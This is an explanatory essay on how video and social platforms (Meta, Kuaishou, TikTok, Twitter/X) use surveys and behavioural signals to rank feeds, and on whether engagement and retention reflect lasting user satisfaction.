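The results include a measure called AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who returned than to a randomly chosen person who didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy, everyone | AUC, everyone | Accuracy, people with little history | AUC, people with little history |
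|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| With Retentive Relevance | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| With Worth Your Time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| With Interest Matching | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. Knowing the answer corrected a net 50 of every 1,000 predictions. For people with little history, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did. But Bakhshi and colleagues report a single baseline for all three surveys, even though they ran them separately and may have reached somewhat different people with each.

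The wording also gives the new question an advantage, since it asks people to predict the same behaviour the model predicts. A man who opens the app every morning will probably say he is likely to return, whatever he has just watched. Much of this should already be clear from his 28 days of history, but if he joined last week, his answer may mainly give the model information about his habits. A better test would ask each person about several videos and check whether they came back more often after the ones they rated highly.

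### Putting the answers into the ranking

To use the question in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a small model to predict the answer for any person and video. "Likely" and "very likely" counted as yes, and "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as no. They dropped neutral answers because including them made the model worse. If p is the predicted chance of a yes, the video's ranking score changes like this:

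- If p is above 0.76, the system adds a fixed bonus, α.
- If p is below 0.38, it subtracts β × (0.38 − p).
- Otherwise, it leaves the score alone.

The paper doesn't give values for α and β. With invented values of 0.05 for α and 0.5 for β, videos with p at 0.80 and 0.95 would both gain 0.05. A video with p at 0.36 would lose 0.01, and one with p at 0.08 would lose 0.15.

The researchers set the upper threshold so that about 80% of the videos above it would deserve the bonus. For the lower threshold, they accepted 60% of videos being correctly demoted, so roughly four in ten demoted videos may be ones that would have made the person want to return. The sliding penalty limits the harm if most of these mistakes lie just below the threshold.

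The test of the new ranking ran for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.030% (±0.026%), or about three extra visits for every 10,000. The researchers count this as retention, although the figure would also rise if loyal users opened the app slightly more often and no additional users stayed. Like rates rose by about 0.17% and skip rates fell by 0.19%.

Complaints changed much more, with negative feedback falling by about 1.5%, reported content by 1.4%, and "not interested" presses by 2.6%. The clearest benefit was therefore that people saw fewer videos they objected to, which is worth having even if it hardly affects how often they visit. The test combined the bonus and the penalty, so it can't show how much each contributed.

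### Why a poor predictor can still be a useful lever

Interest match didn't help predict who would return, but Meta reports that ranking by it improved retention on Facebook Reels. Both findings can be true, because predicting whether someone will return is different from causing them to return.

Suppose each clip that matches a viewer's interests raises the chance that she returns tomorrow by 0.05 percentage points. Learning from her survey answer that one clip matched would then raise her predicted chance of returning from 90% to 90.05%, a difference far too small to detect among 59,000 answers. But if she watches 100 clips in an evening and the new ranking raises the number of matches from 39 to 41, her chance of returning rises from 90% to 90.1%. As calculated earlier, an A/B test could detect a change of that size with about 1.4 million people in each group, and Meta's test covered more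 than 10 million in total.

A measure can also predict return visits well but be of little use for ranking. Someone who has opened an app every day for a month will almost certainly open it tomorrow, so last month's visits are an excellent predictor, but changing tonight's feed can't alter them. The same may be partly true of the question about returning. It raised prediction accuracy by five percentage points, but ranking by it raised sessions by only 0.03%. The comparison is loose because the ranking used predicted answers instead of real ones and adjusted only some of the scores.

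The survey layer may have improved retention on Reels partly because it combined the main model's predictions of likes, viewing and hides better than the old formula did, and not only because it was trained on survey answers. Meta could separate the two effects by training a similar layer on something other than survey answers and comparing the two layers in an A/B test.

Even a good predictor of return may be a weak guide to lasting value. The man who watches comedy clips in bed every night could truthfully answer "very likely" after each one and later wish he had slept instead. A platform that promoted clips with such answers would give him more reasons to stay up. The correlations for learning and do-it-yourself videos are more encouraging, because those answers tracked whether people thought their time was well spent. But people made both judgements straight after a video, so the correlations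 don't show whether they would still think so later.

Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day returns and a 14-day test don't establish "longer-run user value effects", and that the survey covers single videos rather than whole sessions. The 2026 version is more cautious than the preprint. Bakhshi and colleagues (2025) criticised engagement signals for failing to capture "long-term user satisfaction and retention", while the 2026 abstract refers only to "future return to the platform". In a checklist at the end of the 2026 paper, they name the risk of optimising for retention at the expense of well-being and refer readers to the discussion section, which doesn't address it.

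### Questionnaires at Kuaishou and TikTok

Kuaishou's engineers chose a plainer question, "Are you satisfied with this video?" They report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (January 2026) that the question appears on about 0.5% of video views and that fewer than 2% of those questionnaires get a response. So the platform receives less than one answer per 10,000 views.

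People can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" without leaving the video. The question appears only after they have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so they have seen enough to judge. This excludes many people who swipe away at once, who may be the least satisfied. Meta's surveys for *Retentive Relevance* included these people.

If Kuaishou trained one model on all the data together, the clicks and views would outweigh the few questionnaire answers. It therefore adds a small set of parameters that learn only from the questionnaires. The main part of the model can use what these parameters have learned, but training on clicks and views can't change them.

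A further training step moves the main model's ranking towards the answers. It uses pairs of videos, one that got a better answer than the other, and a method called direct preference optimisation. Engineers developed this method to train language models on people's choices between two replies. Kuaishou's version tries to make this quantity small:

−log σ(0.1 × [log(m₁/m₂) − log(q₁/q₂)])

Here m₁ and m₂ are the main model's scores for the better and worse video, q₁ and q₂ are the scores from the part trained on questionnaires, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the questionnaire part gives the pair 0.6 and 0.3, but the main model gives them 0.4 and 0.5. The bracket is then log 0.8 − log 2, or about −0.92. Training raises the main model's score for the better video and lowers the other, with larger changes the further the main model lags behind the questionnaire part.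 Kuaishou trains both parts continuously, so new answers can affect the ranking without engineers periodically retraining a separate survey model.

The engineers tested this system for seven days in two settings on a short-video platform.

| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
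| Videos forwarded to others | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

Training on satisfaction didn't reduce viewing on Kuaishou, which removes one possible reason for a company to avoid it. The engineers take the extra viewing as a sign of "sustained user value", but a week is too short to show that, and they describe the survey question as measuring the immediate experience of the current video. They also found that people engaged more than usual with videos that satisfied them and less than usual with videos that dissatisfied them, and they treat this as evidence that the answers are reliable. This is somewhat reassuring, but if the answers matched behaviour perfectly, the survey would provide no new information.

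TikTok uses surveys partly to find videos that people think it shouldn't show. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes one survey about whether people liked videos they had recently watched and another about whether a video was suitable for TikTok. Anyone who answers "no" or "only for 18+" to the second chooses a reason, such as that the video is sexually suggestive, violent, spam or uninteresting. A model predicts the chance of each answer, and TikTok adds these predictions to its ranking formula.

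Answers to the question about suitability can show objections that answers about satisfaction don't. For example, a woman may laugh at a cruel prank and still think it doesn't belong on an app her nephew uses.

To correct for people who ignore surveys, Yu and colleagues use the same kind of weights as Google's researchers. The number of surveys a person has answered before is one of the best predictors of whether they will respond. Among the quarter of people least likely to respond, the correction raised the AUC of the satisfaction predictions from 0.71 to 0.855. Yu's team could check this only on people in that group who had responded, so the result is little evidence of how well the correction works for people who never do.

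TikTok seldom gets survey answers from the same person about several videos, so it is hard to test whether the model can rank videos for that person. The researchers used likes, shares and saves in place of good answers, and dislikes and reports in place of bad ones. The original satisfaction model ranked a video the person had responded to positively above one they hadn't about 70% of the time, and the improved version about 72%. A similar test is still needed for the question about returning, although this one uses behaviour to check a survey meant to capture what behaviour misses.

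After TikTok launched the survey model, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57%, and survey answers in which users called a video inappropriate by 2.06%. In a longer experiment, improvements to the model's design raised retention by 0.01%. That seems to be the difference between two versions of the survey model, so the full effect of using surveys could be larger.

Yu and colleagues concede that some people may answer at random. Suppose 90% of viewers like one video and 70% like another, but a fifth of the answers are coin tosses. The survey would then show 82% and 66%. The more popular video would still score higher, but TikTok would need nearly twice as many answers to detect the difference with the same confidence.

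## Which signals track lasting satisfaction

Meta, Kuaishou and TikTok each tested surveys on their own apps, so their results can't show how surveys compare with other signals elsewhere. People who have run such tests at several companies can make broader comparisons, although most of their results are private. The 2024 workshop on ranking signals brought together 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms.

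### What platform staff agreed on

The organisers drafted 20 claims in advance, and the group spent eight hours revising them and looking for agreement. Cunningham and colleagues then wrote up the results with whatever public evidence they could find.

The best-supported claim is that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back. When a platform drops it, the loss in time spent seems to grow over time. In an early Facebook test of a mostly chronological feed, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In the three-month test of 2020, the average loss was 20%. The two feeds may have differed, but a ten-day test could clearly miss much of the effect.

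Participants thought that time spent matters more for retention than a view, and a long comment more than a short one. They also gave more weight to deliberate acts, such as bookmarking a post or following its author. The only public evidence cited is YouTube's move from clicks to watch time, which doesn't show whether comments or bookmarks matter.

They also agreed that quality scores often improve long-term retention. A quality score rates an item without regard to who is viewing it, for example by how informative or spammy it is. A company might miss the benefit if its tests are too short. When YouTube demoted tabloid videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, and only after three months had it recovered and begun to rise above the comparison group's. A company that ran a two-week test would probably have dropped the change.

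Five of the seven platforms were already using survey answers about individual items. Several reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though not every survey did. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of such a correlation. Meta and Kuaishou have since published some, but the gains they quantified are only a few hundredths of a percent.

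Complaints are another useful signal, though a rare one. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when it ranked posts partly by predicting who would dismiss them, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

Answers to surveys about a platform as a whole are much harder to change. In a 2018 test, Facebook's points for meaningful interactions raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and those who had gone without it for six months. The complaints about feed quality that Facebook's data scientists heard that summer were more negative than these results. Comparing people on the new and old rankings gives better evidence of what the change caused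 than complaints do, but people can dislike their feeds more without changing their opinion of Facebook.

The group's agreement is some evidence for its conclusions, because its members had seen private experiments on a larger scale than any university can run, and staff of rival companies had come to similar conclusions about different products. But outsiders can't check those experiments, and companies that copy one another's methods may also share their mistakes. The group also mostly compared signals by their effect on retention. If retention is a poor measure of satisfaction, agreement among seven platforms about what improves retention may not show what satisfies people.

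### An impulsive self and a considered self

Behaviour is a poor guide to satisfaction when people do things that, on reflection, they don't want to do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host refills it, assuming that the guest wants more, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. The assumption would be safer with a bowl of salad, which the guest is less likely to eat against their better judgement.

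Their model applies this to a feed by dividing each user into an impulsive self and a considered self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. The considered self also decides whether to open the app, and only that self's gains and losses count as the user's real ones. The model assumes that the platform's only goal is to make users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour.

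Suppose a woman watches two clips, each worth 0.1 more to her than the time it took, so the visit leaves her 0.2 better off. After a change to the feed, she watches five clips, each worth 0.1 less than the time it took, and the visit leaves her 0.5 worse off. A company that measures time spent would record an improvement. In the model, she wouldn't open the app if she expected a loss, so this can happen only when a visit turns out worse than she expected.

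The full model uses four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item while the considered self still wants more.
- w is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time an item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants another.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. The considered self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − w. Once it has had enough, impulse may keep the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average. These are worth nothing to the considered self, and each costs w in lost time. Adding the phases gives

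expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value = (v − w)/(1 − q) − w × p/(1 − p)

If the expected value is below zero, the user stays away. The table shows what happens as a platform makes its content more moreish, with v = 3, w = 1 and q = 0.5.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Value per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | no visits | 0 |

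This is the "junk food" case. Each step down to 0.8 makes visits longer but less valuable to the user, who suddenly quits below that point. A platform that aimed for the longest possible visits would settle at 0.8, where the user gains nothing.

In the "salad" case, visits grow longer because people want more of what they are getting. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the average visit also grows from two items to five, but its value rises from 4 to 10. The platform records five items in both cases, although one visit is worth ten times as much as the other. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that aiming for engagement is nearly harmless if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

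Besides favouring moreish content, ranking by engagement can favour content that makes people take longer to get what they came for, such as a series of instructional videos where one short video would do. This can happen without any loss of self-control, as with the slow tap-repair video.

Treating what people want on reflection as what they really want is a choice that not everyone will accept. A man may plan to watch only lectures because he thinks he should, then enjoy an hour of comedy without harm. The model can account for this if he also values comedy on reflection, but it can't be used to distinguish a wise plan from a needlessly strict one.

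### Using surveys to interpret session length

Surveys produce far less data than viewing does, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to find out when engagement can be trusted. A platform would ask people how much they had gained from the session they had just finished, then compare the answers with how long the sessions lasted. Their theorem states what it should find:

- If q is greater than p, sessions beyond a certain length become more valuable the longer they are.
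- If p is greater than q, sessions beyond a certain length become less valuable the longer they are.
- If the two are equal, longer sessions are more valuable only if v is more than twice w.

This is because very long sessions mostly consist of whichever phase tends to last longer. Someone who has watched thirty clips probably wanted most of them if q is greater than p, but if p is greater, she probably had enough early on and kept watching.

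For the feed in the table with p at 0.75, the theorem's formula gives an average value of 2.0 for a session of one item and 2.2 for a session of three. The value then drops to 1.7 for five items, about zero for eight and −1.5 for ten. A platform that saw this pattern could conclude that its content was valuable but too moreish, and help people to stop sooner. It would need far fewer answers to draw this curve than to predict everyone's opinion of every video.

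Applying this would be harder than the theorem suggests. Retired people may have longer sessions than parents of small children and also be happier with them, because they have more free time. A platform would therefore have to compare sessions by the same person, or by people in similar circumstances. The survey question also has to measure regret about the whole session, which someone asked at one in the morning may not feel until they wake up. YouTube already asks some people to rate their experience that day, which is closer to the measure used in the theorem than a rating of one video.

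Platforms can also learn about moreishness without surveys. If many people leave as soon as the app suggests a break, they were probably continuing on impulse. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

### When coming back is a considered choice

In the model, the considered self decides whether to open the app, so return visits are better evidence of value than minutes spent. But they are still crude evidence, because a user comes back as long as she expects any gain. The user in the table keeps returning while the value of a visit falls from 4 to almost nothing, and a company that tracked only retention would see no change until she quit.

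Some people quit a feed sooner than others, which provides an earlier warning. Someone with better things to do, for whom w is 1.3 instead of 1, would visit the feed if it had no moreishness but would give it up when p reached 0.75. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the number of users as well as the length of their visits. If some users leave while the rest make longer visits, the feed is probably becoming more like junk food.

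When people return to an app out of habit, their return doesn't show that they wanted to. Someone who opens an app whenever they step into a lift, for example, hasn't considered whether the visit is worthwhile. The model doesn't cover habit, which is left for future work, but it does cover videos that reach people through links and other apps. Someone who comes across a clip in a group chat has started watching before they could think it over and decline. Notifications may work in a similar way.

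Experiments suggest that people can keep returning to a service without benefiting from it. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people induced to stay off social media appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. Happiness isn't the only thing people want from these services, since someone may put up with Facebook to see photographs of a grandchild. But the results are hard to explain if people open social media only when it's worth their while, because staying off it should then make them worse off.

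Return visits are better evidence of lasting satisfaction when people have to stop and decide, for example whether to pay for another month, reinstall a deleted app or come back after a long absence, than when they return without thinking. Answers to Meta's survey question about returning are also weaker evidence when returning takes no thought. The same would be true of an early forecast of return visits, even one that matched later results as often as the forecasts in Netflix's 200-test study did.

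### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

If impulse distorts behaviour, the posts people engage with should differ from those they say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025).

The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through a website for paid online tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and hid the page so that they wouldn't see the tweets yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all of these tweets in random order and said which emotions each one expressed, which emotions it made them feel, whether it was political, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

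The differences below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the answers varied for the chronological tweets.

| Ranked tweets compared with chronological tweets | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility across the political divide | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
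| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets also made readers feel slightly happier. But for a system meant to find what each person wants, the improvement over chronological tweets was tiny. If the answers followed a bell curve, people would prefer a randomly chosen ranked tweet to a chronological one about 52 times in 100, or about 45 times in 100 for political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so judging the feed by time spent gave quite a different result from judging it by what people said they wanted.

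Milli and colleagues also worked out what a feed based on people's answers would contain. They gave each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, and its tweets made readers happier.

This feed also had a serious drawback. It was less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile mainly because people had rejected attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

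The drawback may be avoidable. Many tweets were tied because there were only three possible scores, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they instead put the less hostile of the tied tweets first, the feed contained much less hostility towards opponents and no longer leaned further towards the reader's own side. The small pool of tweets may also have exaggerated the problem. About half were there because Twitter had expected people to engage with them, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce.

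*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found a different pattern. The feeds participants arranged themselves differed from an engagement-based feed even more than a random feed did. Yet the self-arranged and engagement-based feeds contained similar amounts of news from across the political divide, and participants said they wanted diverse views. Many of those interviewed were political independents, who have less reason to defend one side, so the result may not hold for committed partisans.

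The audit captured each feed only once, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It also reordered tweets using answers people had already given, most of which a platform would have to predict. If those predictions had a correlation of 0.2 with the real answers, choosing from the same tweets would improve ratings only about a fifth as much. A platform could make up part of the difference by choosing from thousands of posts instead of twenty.

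### Likes and reposts match people's values better than replies

Some kinds of behaviour are closer to people's stated wishes than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, the study of 715 X users and their personal values. They ranked 19 values twice for each person, first by how important the values were to that person and then by how strongly they were associated with the person's actions. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings match perfectly, and a negative correlation means that they tend to run in opposite directions.

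| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Posts from the accounts people followed also matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X's ranking favoured correlated at −0.15 with users' own, so people's choices of whom to follow reflected their values better than X's selection of posts from those accounts did.

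These results qualify the workshop's view that effortful actions are the most valuable. A reply takes more effort than a like, but people often reply because a post has annoyed them. The two findings are compatible because the workshop was discussing retention, and people who return every day to argue still count as retained. A company that wants to know what people value should therefore look for deliberate choices, which don't always take the most effort.

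The figures for each type of action rest on little data. Epstein and colleagues recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people over 24 hours, and only about 65 of these would have been replies. Reposts may also seem to track people's values more closely than they do, because people present an ideal version of themselves both when they repost publicly and when they answer a questionnaire about their values.

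### The case against asking people

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, because people give up nothing by stating a preference. Someone who tells Netflix that she loves foreign documentaries loses nothing if she never watches one, whereas watching takes up her time. Milli and colleagues mention two of the economists' reasons: stated preferences may not predict behaviour, and people may give the answers they think the researcher wants.

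Like Goodrow's defence of watch time, that argument is much weaker for a feed that starts the next clip before the viewer chooses it. People's aspirations can also be worth knowing even when they don't live up to them. A man who says he wants to read more long articles but watches football clips may be flattering himself, or he may want help with a habit he dislikes. Showing him more articles and asking a month later whether he was glad of them would help to tell which.

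People in the Twitter audit don't seem to have answered only to make themselves look good, either. If they had been trying to seem fair-minded, they would have rejected attacks on their opponents as readily as attacks on their own side, and they didn't. That makes their answers more believable as a record of what they wanted, but the answers also show that wanting something on reflection doesn't make it good for anyone else.

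A more practical worry about surveys is that satisfied people may be more likely to respond, and platforms can only partly correct for that. But clicks and comments overrepresent heavy users, so a random survey that many people decline may still represent quiet users better than even a complete record of clicks and comments would.

Mood also affects ratings. A viewer who has just missed a train may give two stars to a clip she would have enjoyed at home. Moods that vary at random make each answer less reliable but largely cancel out over thousands of answers. When the video itself creates the mood, asking more people doesn't help, because a thrilling but empty video can earn high ratings from everyone who has just finished it. To correct for this, the platform would have to ask again later, when fewer people would answer and viewers would have forgotten most of what they watched.

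Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can also try different survey wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. They cite a claim by former Facebook employees that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Facebook may have had good reasons for demoting those posts, but if the claim is true, it used the survey to support a decision about accuracy rather than to learn what users valued.

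Behavioural measures such as cancellations have an advantage over surveys because they don't depend on how a question is worded. However, a company can change behaviour without changing what people value, by making cancelling difficult, sending more notifications or removing the pause between videos. Surveys and behaviour therefore mislead in different ways, and a change that improves both is more convincing than one that improves only the measure the company was aiming for.

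### Experiments that last for months

To test whether considered preferences lead to lasting satisfaction, researchers would have to give people a feed based on what they say they want, run it for months, and then ask them whether they are better off. Recent studies have done parts of this.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) interviewed people about what they wanted to see and built feeds from their answers. Participants preferred the new feed 48% of the time, preferred a baseline feed that ignored their answers 29% of the time, and had no preference 23% of the time. Another group filled in a structured form instead, and their preferences were almost evenly split between the two feeds. This suggests that how a platform asks matters a lot, and that people may need help to work out what they want.

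First impressions may not last. *PILOT* (2025) tested tools that let people write and adjust the rules for their own feeds, but only briefly and with small groups, most of whom worked or studied in science and technology. The researchers couldn't tell whether people would keep their rules up to date or whether the feeds would improve. Upkeep could be a serious obstacle, because workshop participants reported that at most a few percent of users touch the ranking controls that platforms already offer.

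A much longer experiment tested rankings meant to reduce political hostility rather than give users what they asked for. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues recruited 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension showed each person either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Some alternatives promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, or that both Democrats and Republicans were likely to find valuable. Others added reliable news or posts that contradicted political stereotypes.

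People with the new feeds spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The gap between their feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Well-being did not change detectably.

Users' ratings of their recent experiences on social media fell by 0.038 SD with the new feeds, and the declines were clearest among people who got extra news or posts that challenged stereotypes. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray and colleagues suggest that news about political opponents may be depressing, and acknowledge that they did little testing with users beforehand. They add that the feeds with extra news and stereotype-challenging posts replaced some posts with others from accounts that people didn't follow, which may have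 removed material users cared about. That explanation fits the evidence from X that people's choice of accounts reflects their values.

The effects were small, and the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people do much of their scrolling. The sample also left out anyone who removed the extension within a week, which may have excluded the people who disliked the new feed most. Still, six months is long enough for much of the novelty to wear off. The extra time on X also shows that a platform's existing ranking doesn't always maximize the time people spend there, so a change made for other reasons won't necessarily reduce viewing time.

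Researchers could use the same method to test stated preferences. They could interview people about what they want, rank posts accordingly for six months, and then ask participants whether they were glad of the result. After that, they could turn the extension off and see who switched it back on.
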